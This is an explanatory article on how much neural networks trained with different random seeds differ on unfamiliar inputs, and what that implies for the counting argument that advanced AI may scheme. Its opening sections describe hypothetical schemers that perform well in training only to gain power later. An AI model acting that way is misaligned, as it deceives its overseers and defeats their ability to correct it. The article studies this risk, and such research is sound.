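# Run-to-run variance in out-of-distribution behavior as models grow

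## What is run-to-run variance, and why does it matter to the counting argument for scheming?

Run-to-run variance is how much the behavior of neural networks differs when they share training data, architecture and training procedure, and only the random choices within training differ. Two such networks can get almost the same test score and still answer many individual questions differently. This matters to engineers in practice. For example, *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber et al., 2021) describes a disease-detection model whose predictions change each time somebody retrains it.

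This variance also matters to a dispute in AI safety. According to the counting argument for scheming, an advanced AI system may well behave properly in training only as a means to power later, because so many different goals would lead it to do so. The argument depends on the assumption that good behavior in training does not determine behavior elsewhere. Repeating the training and comparing the resulting models seems to be a way to test that assumption. Developers keep building larger models, so it matters how the comparison changes with size. Most direct measurements stop at about 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is small compared with current systems.

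### Runs, seeds and distributions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many parameters, most of them weights that set how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random. The training program feeds the network a small batch of examples, compares its outputs with the desired ones, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats with the next batch. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and the whole process from random weights to finished network is a training run.

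The seed is the number from which the program generates its random choices. For image classifiers, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) divides these choices into the starting weights, the order of the examples, and the random flips and shifts of the training images. In principle, the same program with the same seed produces the same network every time, but in practice it may not. Bhojanapalli and colleagues held all of these choices fixed and trained a small network five times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The five networks gave identical predictions on ordinary processors, but on graphics processors, tiny differences in the arithmetic led them to disagree on 3.7% of the test images.

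Jordan pushed this further by multiplying a single randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start of training and changing nothing else. After 128 passes through the data, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, while networks trained with different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. Long training amplifies almost any small difference, so in experiments of this kind a different seed amounts to a small change at the start, and it matters little which random choice causes that change.

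Inputs are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution when they differ from it systematically. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, next to a wall. A new level with the coin there is in-distribution, even though the agent has never seen it, while a level with the coin somewhere else is out-of-distribution.

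The trained agent did well on the familiar kind of level, but when the researchers moved the coin, it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication, and *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, hardly better than the 55.50% of a script that randomly moved or jumped to the right. On the training levels, "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn exactly the same reward, so the training signal could not favor either. This is underdetermination, in which several ways of behaving on new inputs fit the training data equally well. More varied data resolved it in the replication, where an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins wherever they were.

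### The counting argument

The fullest statement of the argument is in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023). He defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training specifically to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. His argument assumes that the AI pursues goals, that it understands that it is in training and how the training works, and that performing well really is a good way for it to gain power later. Under these assumptions, he asks which kinds of AI would earn high reward, using "reward" loosely for whatever feedback the training process provides.

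An AI whose developers reward it for collecting gold coins within an episode, the period over which its performance is scored in training, might collect them for several reasons. It might want gold coins, or the reward itself, or something that coincided with gold coins in training. Carlsmith's example of the last is an AI that wants "gold round things" when coins were the only gold round things it encountered in training. Each of these goals must be closely related to what the training rewards. Or the AI might want paperclips over all of time, or staples, or happiness, and collect coins now because performing well keeps it in a position to get what it wants later. Almost any ambitious long-term goal could give an AI this last reason to collect coins.

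From here the argument is short:

1. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals in order to earn high reward.
2. Schemers can earn high reward with a very wide range of goals.
3. So, in a sense, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the AIs that earn high reward.
4. So, other things equal, SGD should be expected to select a schemer.

"More" is imprecise here. Carlsmith notes that the space of possible goals is not well defined and seems infinite, so a rigorous version of the argument would need a way to measure regions of that space.

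Carlsmith distinguishes two forms of the argument by how they treat the third step. The strict counting argument goes directly from "there are more schemers" to "absent further argument, SGD probably selects a schemer". On its most natural reading, it assumes that training is equally likely to produce any individual model that earns high reward. Carlsmith hesitates to accept this, and gives the example of a man named Bob who is going out to eat. Even if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we can infer little about where Bob went without knowing which food he likes. Similarly, SGD might favor one class of models over another, regardless of how many models are in each.

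The hazy counting argument relies on a weaker premise, that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still earn high reward. The conclusion is that scheming deserves substantive weight unless there is some additional reason to think training will not produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this version "unprincipled and informal", but says it is the one that moves him. His overall estimate, which he says comes from his gut, is about a 25% chance that a goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level model trained with standard methods would be performing well in substantial part in order to gain power. He also says the counting argument underlies most of the other arguments for expecting schemers.

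Both forms rest on the underdetermination premise: good performance in training is compatible with many different goals, and those goals lead to different behavior in situations that training did not cover. Under this premise, training narrows the field to models that earn high reward, but the field is still wide afterwards. Carlsmith also discusses a bad argument that ignores such narrowing, which concludes that building a car is hopeless because most arrangements of car parts are not a car. Engineers do not arrange the parts at random. The counting argument also needs two further claims, that most of the remaining goals are schemers' goals and that SGD has no strong preference among them, and critics attack these as well. CoinRun illustrates only the premise, since its agent has no notion of being in training and nobody supposes that it schemes.

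### Why seeds look like a test

If performance in training does not determine what a model does elsewhere, something else must, and one candidate is chance. A developer can vary chance by changing the random seed and keeping everything else fixed. On the strict reading of the counting argument, each run resembles a draw from a very large collection of models that all earn high reward. Two draws should rarely match, so runs with different seeds might be expected to behave alike in training and differently outside it. This experiment is attractive because it only requires training twice and comparing how the two models behave. It does not require identifying a goal from a network's weights, which nobody can yet do reliably.

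The other candidate is inductive bias, the tendency of SGD and the architecture to prefer some solutions to others when the data permit both. A strong bias would lead every run to the same solution even if the data permitted many. Carlsmith allows that SGD may favor one class of model as a whole, and he worries more about schemers if training is path dependent, because a model could then land on a schemer's goal early and get stuck there. Comparing seeds therefore gives evidence most directly about the role of chance.

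The test is awkward to apply to scheming itself. A schemer that wants paperclips and a schemer that wants staples would both collect the coins, and both would try to pass any evaluation they recognized. Their disagreement might show only when a real opportunity for power came along. Researchers can measure only the more ordinary matter of whether runs generalize alike on unfamiliar inputs, and whether that changes with model size. Carlsmith is also concerned with much larger models than those measured. His toy calculations assume a trillion parameters, about a thousand times the size at which most of the direct measurements end.

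### Scores, answers and shared mistakes

Runs can agree in several senses. Suppose two agents each play the same 100 CoinRun levels with the coin moved, and each gets the coin in 50 of them. Their average scores are identical, but their results could match on every level or, if one succeeds exactly where the other fails, on none. Even if they match on every level, comparing them with each other won't reveal that both run past the coin on the other 50.

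The spread of average scores across runs is the easiest of these to measure, and for standard image classifiers it is small. Jordan trained the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. The average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Most of that spread came from the limited number of test images. When Jordan split the test images into halves, the best quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other, and he estimated the standard deviation of the underlying accuracy at 0.033 points. This standard deviation depends on the test inputs. Across 1,000 runs on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the corresponding figure was 0.034 points on ordinary test images and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object.

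Pairwise disagreement, or churn, is the share of inputs on which two trained models give different answers. It can be large even when accuracy varies little between runs. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained ten networks on ImageNet. Their accuracies averaged 76% with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, but pairs of networks disagreed on 15.2% of the test images on average.

Shared bias is a departure from the intended behavior that all the runs have in common. It produces no disagreement between runs, so finding it requires comparing them with what the developers wanted. The same ImageNet experiment shows a good deal of it. On images that one network got wrong, a second network gave a different answer only 44.8% of the time, so about 55% of the time the two gave the same wrong answer out of 1,000 possible labels. Some of those images may have doubtful official labels, but independent mistakes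 would coincide far less often.

Networks with different architectures can also make similar mistakes out of distribution. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested sixteen image networks trained on ImageNet on three kinds of out-of-distribution pictures: line drawings, silhouettes, and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. In all three tests, the networks agreed with one another on which pictures they got wrong more than human observers agreed with one another. The networks' mistakes were only weakly related to the humans' mistakes, and on the line drawings and the shape-and-texture images the overlap was close to chance. A researcher who compared only the networks would have seen consistent behavior and might have taken it as a sign that the task has one natural solution.

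### Why agreement rises with accuracy

Larger models usually make fewer errors, and this alone makes them agree more. When two models give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. The inputs on which they disagree therefore all lie among the inputs that one or the other gets wrong, and it follows that

churn ≤ (error rate of model 1) + (error rate of model 2).

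Two models that are each 80% accurate can disagree on up to 40% of inputs, and two that are each 95% accurate can disagree on up to 10%. They reach these maximums only if they never err on the same input. If they make identical mistakes, they never disagree, whatever their accuracy.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues' figures show where real networks fall between these limits. In the table, the ceiling is twice the average error rate, and the other columns are averages over ten runs.

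| Image collection | Accuracy | Ceiling on churn | Measured churn | Churn where one model is right | Churn where that model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 12.1% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 53.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 87.2% | 25.7% | 14.3% | 5.9% | 70.4% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 48.0% | 15.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 53.5% | 26.8% | 11.4% | 68.8% |
| iNaturalist (species) | 61.0% | 78.1% | 27.0% | 9.5% | 54.3% |

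On three of the five collections, measured churn is close to half the ceiling, and so close to the error rate of a single model. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found this near-equality across several kinds of network, and found that churn followed even slight changes in test error as they varied width, depth and other settings. They also show that the two must be equal on average if the runs, as a group, are well calibrated. For example, if 70% of runs label a picture "cat" and 30% label it "dog", two runs picked at random disagree on it with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. If the group is calibrated, 70% of such pictures are cats and 30% are dogs, so a single run errs with probability 0.7 × 0.3 (labeling a cat "dog") plus 0.3 × 0.7 (labeling a dog "cat"), which is also 42%.

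The relation is only approximate. ImageNet and CIFAR-100 have similar accuracies in the table but very different churn, so accuracy alone does not determine churn across tasks. Jiang and colleagues trained models on, say, photographs and tested them on paintings, cartoons or sketches of the same objects. They found that the relation held for many pairs of training and test material but failed for others. Where it does hold, a falling churn rate across larger models only reflects the falling error rate, and is not further evidence that the runs have come to resolve open questions in the same way.

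One remedy is to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Geirhos and colleagues count how often two models are both right or both wrong, and compare this with the overlap expected if the models had the same accuracies but erred independently. For accuracies p and q, the expected overlap is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is 82% for two models at 90% and 50% for two at 50%. Their measure, error consistency, is the observed overlap minus the expected overlap, divided by the largest value that difference could take. An observed overlap of 91% between the 90% models and one of 75% between the 50% models both give an error consistency of 0.5.

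Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when the answers differ, so two models that are always wrong get a perfect score even if they never give the same answer. They built a replacement that compares the models' actual answers and the probabilities assigned to them, to test whether more capable language models make more similar mistakes. Neither measure removes the effect of question difficulty. Errors concentrated on questions that are hard for any model will overlap more than independent errors would, even if the models are no more alike in other ways.

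A fair test of scale therefore has to look at the errors themselves, or at inputs for which training never supplied an answer. High training accuracy does not force agreement on such inputs, so two CoinRun agents that both score perfectly in training can differ on every level where the coin has moved. Skill can still confound the comparison. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* separates levels where the agent dies or gets stuck from levels where it reaches the far end and misses the coin. A comparison of small and large agents needs the same separation, because two larger agents that both die less often will agree more for that reason alone, whatever their goals.

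## Do runs that score alike in testing differ on unfamiliar inputs?

Runs with nearly identical test scores can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers established this between 2019 and 2021 using models of fixed size that are small by current standards, and their work raised the question of how scale affects these differences. Later studies extended the finding from fine-tuning to pretraining. They also qualified it by showing that most score differences between seeds on ordinary test inputs are noise.

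### One hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google pretrained on books and Wikipedia by having it fill in missing words. Developers adapt it to a task by adding a small output layer and fine-tuning the whole network on labeled examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples.

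The 100 models learned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their training examples came from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. On new pairs from the same collection, all the models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and all 100 were wrong on 526, a few of which arguably have incorrect official labels.

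A model can do well on MNLI without understanding much grammar, because when one sentence implies another, the two tend to share many words. HANS, a test that McCoy, Linzen and another colleague had built earlier, checks whether a model relies on shortcuts based on this overlap. The broadest shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This assumption is right for some pairs in HANS and wrong for others. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The only answers are implied and not implied, so guessing scores 50%, and a model that always follows the shortcut scores 0% on the pairs where the shortcut is wrong.

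The table gives the accuracy of the 100 models on the five kinds of pair where the word-overlap shortcut fails.

| Kind of pair | First sentence | Second sentence (not implied) | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
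| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

On four of the five, some seeds produced models that nearly always followed the shortcut, while others produced models that usually did not. On the fifth, passive sentences, all 100 models failed on almost every example, so this bias was shared. The other two shortcuts in HANS also produced mostly shared failure. One of them is to treat a sentence as implying any unbroken string of words inside it. Where this is wrong, the models' accuracy ranged only from 1% to 14%. The effect of the seed therefore varied widely across the questions that MNLI left open.

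Earlier experiments had found similar spreads on artificial tasks whose training sets deliberately left out certain kinds of example. McCoy and colleagues showed that the spread also occurs with ordinary training text. They suggest that training can end at many solutions and is not biased toward any one of them, so small accidents determine which one a run reaches. They think stronger inductive biases or more varied training sentences would reduce the spread.

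### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that it is a general problem for runs with similar test scores to behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. This is underdetermination from the point of view of an engineer who has to deploy one of those models.

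Their simplest illustration is an epidemic. In a standard model, the number of infected people at first grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the daily transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious, so early data determine only this difference. Both β = 0.15 with D = 20 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 give growth of about 10% a day. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 1.5% in the second. The pair that a program fits to the early data depends on its starting guess, and those data can't show whether the pair is wrong.

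For neural networks, nobody can write down the equally good solutions in this way, so D'Amour and colleagues sample them:

1. Train the same model several times, changing only the seed or some similarly small detail.
2. Confirm that the resulting models score nearly the same on ordinary test data.
3. Give them stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe a particular requirement, such as recognizing blurred pictures or ignoring a person's gender.
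4. Check whether the spread on the stress tests is large, whether ordinary scores predict it, and whether it reflects systematic differences between the models.

A large spread between runs shows that training did not fully determine the model's behavior. A small spread is inconclusive, because a handful of seeds covers only a small part of the possible solutions.

The same reasoning separates underspecification from ordinary loss of performance on new kinds of data. D'Amour and colleagues use the term structural failure for cases where the training data favor the wrong behavior. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks were informative in training, so the best-scoring model had to use them, and every run should share the defect. If the data instead permit both a good solution and a bad one, different runs can fail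 in different ways. Variation between runs therefore points to underspecification, while a uniform drop in accuracy points to a structural failure.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports results for ResNet-50 image classifiers trained on ImageNet with 50 different seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across runs. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The spread between runs grew more than twentyfold but was still small compared with the average drop of 56 points.

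They also tested a larger network that was pretrained on far more photographs and then fine-tuned in 30 separate runs. It was more accurate on every stress test, but the standard deviation of its accuracy across runs was still 1.9 points on pictures with altered contrast, against 0.1 on ordinary images. D'Amour and colleagues speculated that as models grow, underspecification might account for a larger share of the remaining errors. Results from their two networks aren't enough to tell whether this is true, because the networks differ in training data as well as size, and all 30 runs of the larger one started from the same pretrained weights.

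Their language experiment tested for gender stereotypes. They trained five copies of the 340-million-parameter BERT-large from different pretraining seeds and fine-tuned each one 20 times. One of the tasks was to rate how similar two sentences are. They compared each model's rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its rating for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking", and repeated this for many professions. They then calculated the correlation between these differences and the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation is near zero if a model doesn't rely on the stereotype and high if it does.

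All 100 models did about equally well on the basic task, correlating with human similarity ratings at 0.87 to 0.90, but their correlations with the employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of models, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the type of model.

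### The pretraining seed

McCoy and colleagues started every run from the same pretrained BERT, and guessed that the spread would be wider if pretraining varied too. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with the five BERT-large copies. Ordinary MNLI accuracy again stayed within about one point, but accuracy on HANS varied widely. Runs that shared a pretraining seed resembled each other more than runs with different pretraining seeds. D'Amour and colleagues also ran stress tests for other weaknesses, such as sensitivity to spelling errors and irrelevant added phrases. Models that did well on one test were often no better than average on another, so the seeds did not simply make some models more robust overall.

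Five pretraining seeds is a small sample. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained 25 copies of a smaller version, BERT-base, with different starting weights and data order, and released them so others could repeat such comparisons. They built five pronoun-resolution systems from each copy and measured bias as D'Amour and colleagues had, by correlation with employment statistics, across 60 occupations. Accuracy was fairly steady at 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, but the bias correlations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

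Some of that range comes from training the pronoun systems, which also involves chance. To see how much, Sellam and colleagues averaged the five scores for each pretraining seed and got 0.45 ± 0.11. They then averaged sets of five scores drawn at random from the whole pool, regardless of seed, and got 0.45 ± 0.05. If pretraining made no difference, the two spreads should have been about the same. The seed averages had nearly five times the variance of the random sets, so most of the variation between seeds came from pretraining.

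When 25 more systems were built on each of five seeds, the results for four of the seeds moved closer together, which suggests that some of the original differences came from small samples. The fifth seed still differed, averaging 0.571 against 0.368 for one of the others, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.009).

Individual answers show the same pattern. On ordinary MNLI pairs, two models disagreed on 6.4% of inputs if they shared a pretraining seed and on 9.9% if they did not. On the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail, the figures were 11.7% and 18.1%. Changing the pretraining seed therefore increased disagreement by 3.5 points on familiar inputs and 6.4 points on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning one pretrained model many times takes far less compute than repeating the whole training process, but it underestimates how much the results can vary.

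### Do the runs fall into groups?

The spread might be a smooth range of reliance on a shortcut, or it might come from a few distinct ways of solving the task. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found evidence of distinct groups. They took pairs of fine-tuned text classifiers and tested networks with weights partway between the two. If these networks also work well, the two classifiers occupy the same region of good solutions, but if the error rises sharply along the way, a barrier separates them.

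On each of three tasks, including MNLI, the models formed clusters. Networks partway between two models in the same cluster worked, but those between models in different clusters performed worse. The clusters also differed on unfamiliar inputs, where models in one behaved as though they ignored word order and models in another relied on shortcuts based on sentence structure.

These runs kept learning the same few strategies, although on a strict reading of the counting argument, two runs should rarely match. The architecture and the data appeared to make a few strategies likely, and chance appeared to determine which of them each run learned. These were all runs of one kind of small model on simple classification tasks, so the number of likely strategies might be quite different for other models or tasks.

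### When differences between seeds are only noise

Jordan's CIFAR-10 runs seem to suggest the opposite, since most of the spread in their scores came from the limited number of test images. He attributes this to each run's errors being nearly independent of one another. Some images are hard and more runs get them wrong, but a run's failure on one image barely helps predict whether it will fail on another. For one pair of images, 36.2% of runs were right on the first and 60.7% on the second. If these results were independent, 21.97% of runs would be right on both, and 21.83% were.

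A test score then behaves like the result of many coin flips, each with its own bias. If εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong, and there are n test images, the variance of the error rate between runs should be

(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

For Jordan's runs, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and he measured 0.149. Choosing the best of many seeds would therefore raise the score on that test but would not give a better model for new images of the same kind.

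D'Amour and colleagues tested whether accuracy varied more among their 50 ImageNet networks than it would if errors fell randomly among them. The spread was not clearly larger than that on ordinary images (p = 0.203), but it was on ObjectNet (p = 0.002), a set of photographs that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

Jordan proves that the variance in true accuracy between runs equals the average covariance of their errors over pairs of inputs, which explains how this can happen. One seed has higher true accuracy than another only if a run that fails on one input is also more likely to fail on others. On ordinary photographs this almost never happens. But the subject-and-object pairs in HANS all test the same thing, so a run that uses the shortcut on one of them will probably use it on most.

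The spread between runs is far too large to come from chance errors on individual sentences. McCoy and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 17 points. With average accuracy at 19%, independent errors would give at most about 4 points on a test of 100 sentences, and less on a longer test. Sentences that expose the shortcut are rare in MNLI, so even a difference this large barely affects the MNLI score.

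The CIFAR-10 result holds only for networks trained for long enough. After only 4 passes through the data, the standard deviation was 0.56 points where coin flips would give 0.22, so at that stage some seeds were better than others. The result also failed on ordinary test data when Jordan fine-tuned BERT-large, though not when he fine-tuned BERT-base. It weakened under distribution shift too, as the figures for sketches in the previous section showed. Jordan calculates that every 50 ImageNet runs will contain, on average, a pair whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point. He does not know why shift has this effect.

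D'Amour and colleagues compared 100 models and found almost no relation between their scores on MNLI, the ordinary test, and on HANS, which tests resistance to shortcuts (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match). The models hardly differed in skill at the task, so the result doesn't show that skill and resistance to shortcuts are unrelated. But if ordinary scores differ mostly by luck, they can't predict much else, and a developer can't find the seed that generalizes well by picking the one with the best ordinary score.

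The size of the effect also depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs researchers choose. Across ImageNet runs, accuracy on sketches had a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point. Accuracy on the swapped sentences in HANS had a standard deviation of 17 points. Sketches mix many kinds of difficulty, and a run's advantages on some can cancel its weaknesses on others. The swapped sentences all test one question that the training data barely address. A comparison of small and large models could therefore find little variance at any size simply because its test mixes many kinds of difficulty.

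## Do wider networks give more reproducible predictions?

The BERT and ImageNet experiments varied the seed but kept the network's size nearly fixed, so they can't show how the spread between runs changes with size. In theory, widening a network by adding units to every layer should shrink the variance from its random starting weights roughly in proportion to 1/width. Experiments support this for easy tasks and early in training, but less well for hard tasks and long training. They also tested networks only on inputs similar to their training data.

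### Why the starting weights matter less in a wide network

Take a network with a single layer of N units between its input and its output. Each unit reacts to the input x in its own way and contributes a number cᵢ(x). The output is the average of these contributions:

f(x) = (c₁(x) + c₂(x) + … + c_N(x)) / N

Before training, the weights are independent random draws, so the units' contributions are independent too. An average of N independent draws with variance σ² has variance σ²/N, because high draws tend to cancel low ones.

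Training could spoil this, because the units learn together and might come to depend on one another. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, summarize the theory of why this hardly happens in very wide networks. In outline:

1. Training adjusts each unit according to the network's errors and the unit's own weights. The other units affect it only through averages over a whole layer.
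2. In a wide layer, those averages are almost the same for every seed.
3. Each unit therefore develops in nearly the same surroundings whatever the seed, and the contributions remain nearly independent draws. Training changes the distribution they come from, but changes it in the same way for every seed.
4. The variance of the output therefore still falls as 1/N.

At infinite width, the starting weights would stop mattering altogether.

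Suppose each contribution has a standard deviation of 4, and so a variance of 16. At width 128, the output has a variance of 16/128, or 0.125. At width 1,024, the variance is 16/1,024, or about 0.016, which is one eighth as large. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical run is from the average run, falls by less, from about 0.35 to 0.125.

Suppose the network answers "yes" when its output is positive and "no" otherwise, and its average output over all seeds is 0.25 for some input. If the outputs follow a bell curve, about 24% of runs at width 128 answer "no", and two runs disagree 36% of the time. At width 1,024, only 2.3% answer "no", and two runs disagree 4.4% of the time. But if the average output is exactly zero, the runs split evenly at both widths, and two runs disagree half the time.

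Widening therefore helps least on inputs near the decision boundary. If inputs' average outputs across runs are spread evenly around that boundary, the share of inputs whose predicted label could change between runs shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation across runs. Churn should then fall as 1/√width, so halving it requires a network four times as wide.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove a related result for classifiers. Two models can give different answers to an input only if the total difference between their predicted probabilities exceeds the gap between the top two probabilities in the less confident model. Their measurements also provide a rough check of the square-root rule. Averaging two separately trained networks halves the variance, as doubling the width should, so the rule predicts about 29% less churn. On CIFAR-10, churn fell by 30%, from 5.72% between single networks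 to 4.02% between averaged pairs. On CIFAR-100, it fell by 24%, from 26.77% to 20.23%. These results support the predicted link between variance and churn, but do not test whether widening a network reduces variance.

A network wide enough to make its starting weights irrelevant might still give different answers after training on the same examples in a different order. All the units see the same batch at the same moment, so the order affects them together and its effects do not average out. In another of Bhojanapalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, churn was 7.96% when both the starting weights and the order varied, and still 5.74% when only the order varied.

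### How wide is wide enough?

Vyas and colleagues tested whether networks of practical size already behave like infinitely wide ones. They trained networks of many widths on the same examples in the same order and compared them throughout training. In the main experiments, they either showed each example once or heavily altered the images on later passes, so the networks had little chance to memorize the examples.

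Under the standard training recipe, a network's internal features change less during training as the network widens, and an infinitely wide network learns no new features. Vyas and colleagues instead used the maximal update parameterization (µP), which rescales the output and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) so that features change at the same pace at every width.

The table gives the width at which the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, followed nearly the same course as in wider networks. In image networks, width is the number of channels in a layer, and each channel detects one kind of pattern across the whole picture.

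| Task | Network | Training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m: classify small pictures | ResNet-18 | One pass through 5 million images | About 128 |
| ImageNet: classify photographs | ResNet-18 | Four passes, with heavily altered images | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103: fill in hidden words | Four-layer transformer | One pass through the text | About 4,000 |

Developers already use widths in this range. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has layers up to 12,288 units wide.

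Two networks can have the same loss and still give different answers, so Vyas and colleagues also looked at individual test inputs. They recorded each network's raw score for the correct answer, before it was converted to a probability. On all three tasks, this score moved toward the widest network's score as width grew, and the gap between successive widths shrank.

This is indirect evidence about run-to-run variance. Networks of different widths start from different random weights, so their agreement suggests that two wide networks with different seeds would also agree. But the measurement does not count how often two networks choose different answers, and the widths in the table apply to the loss curves, not to individual predictions. The networks were also trained on examples in the same order, which removes one of the main sources of churn.

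The results depend on the µP recipe. When Vyas and colleagues trained the same transformers under the standard recipe, the widest ones failed to learn because the learning rate was too large for them. Among the rest, the networks did not get steadily closer to the widest remaining one as width grew. Comparing small and large models under one fixed recipe may therefore measure how well the recipe suits each size.

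### Hard tasks and long training

On CIFAR-5m, networks of quite modest width behaved like wider ones throughout training. On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, networks of different widths behaved alike at first and then diverged, with the narrower ones falling behind earlier. Networks trained on C4, a large collection of web text, showed the same pattern.

A simplified version of the theory shows why small differences build up. Suppose a very wide network's error shrinks with training time t as e^(−kt), where k is the speed of learning. A network of width N learns slightly more slowly, at speed k − a/N for some constant a. Its error is larger by the factor e^(at/N), which grows as training continues. If training lasts twice as long, the network must be twice as wide to keep that factor the same.

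Even this understates the difficulty. After two passes through ImageNet, and one through Wikitext-103, Vyas and colleagues fitted the loss with the formula

loss = C × N^(−β) + D,

where D is the loss that an infinitely wide network would reach. The fit was excellent, but β differed between the tasks and was far from 1, the value that the theory predicts for every task. The 1/width rule is therefore a poor guide to the loss of networks late in training on hard tasks. Vyas and colleagues also warn that their results hold for a fixed length of training, and make no claim about what happens when width and training time increase together. Developers usually increase both.

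### Why many narrow networks do not equal one wide network

If narrow networks differed from wide ones only by random noise, the average of many narrow networks with different seeds would match a wide network. Vyas and colleagues tried this by averaging the outputs of several networks of the same width. On ImageNet, the benefit had largely leveled off by three networks.

A single wide network still beat the averaged predictions of narrower ones. Averaging helped the narrow networks somewhat, but most of the gap remained, and it was larger on harder tasks. Vyas and colleagues call this remaining gap the "bias of narrower width", meaning the disadvantage that narrow networks share regardless of seed.

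They trace this bias to how a network divides up its task. In a simplified setting where the internal features stay fixed, a network learns the target as a sum of patterns, each at its own speed. The loss after time t is

L(t) = Σ aₖ² e^(−2λₖt),

where aₖ is the amount of pattern k in the target and λₖ is the speed at which the network learns it. The speeds were nearly the same at every width. But in narrow networks, more of the target consisted of patterns that they learn slowly, so their loss fell more slowly. An analysis of the trained CIFAR-5m networks gave a similar result.

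Comparing the narrow networks with one another would not have revealed this bias, because several small models could agree closely on some kind of input while a larger model trained on the same data behaved differently. Agreement between seeds at one size is therefore weak evidence about behavior at another size.

### Repeated data and wrong labels

Many image networks train on the same pictures hundreds of times, so they can memorize them. Vyas and colleagues repeated their comparison with several passes through 200,000 images. Networks still differed on the training images, even at the largest widths. On test images, the variance between seeds and the bias caused by limited width both became very small as width grew, so the 1/width argument still seemed a reasonable guide to new images of the same kind.

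This changed when they used 50,000 images and made half of the labels wrong. The variance between seeds was much larger, and some averages of narrow networks did better than averages of wider ones. Wrong labels give a network something arbitrary to memorize, and extra width did not reliably reduce the damage.

Differences can also appear inside networks whose outputs are similar. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) trained image networks of many widths and depths and compared their internal representations, meaning the patterns of activity that inputs produce in each layer. In small networks, corresponding layers had similar representations across seeds. In wide or deep networks, a long stretch of later layers shared nearly the same representation, which differed sharply between seeds.

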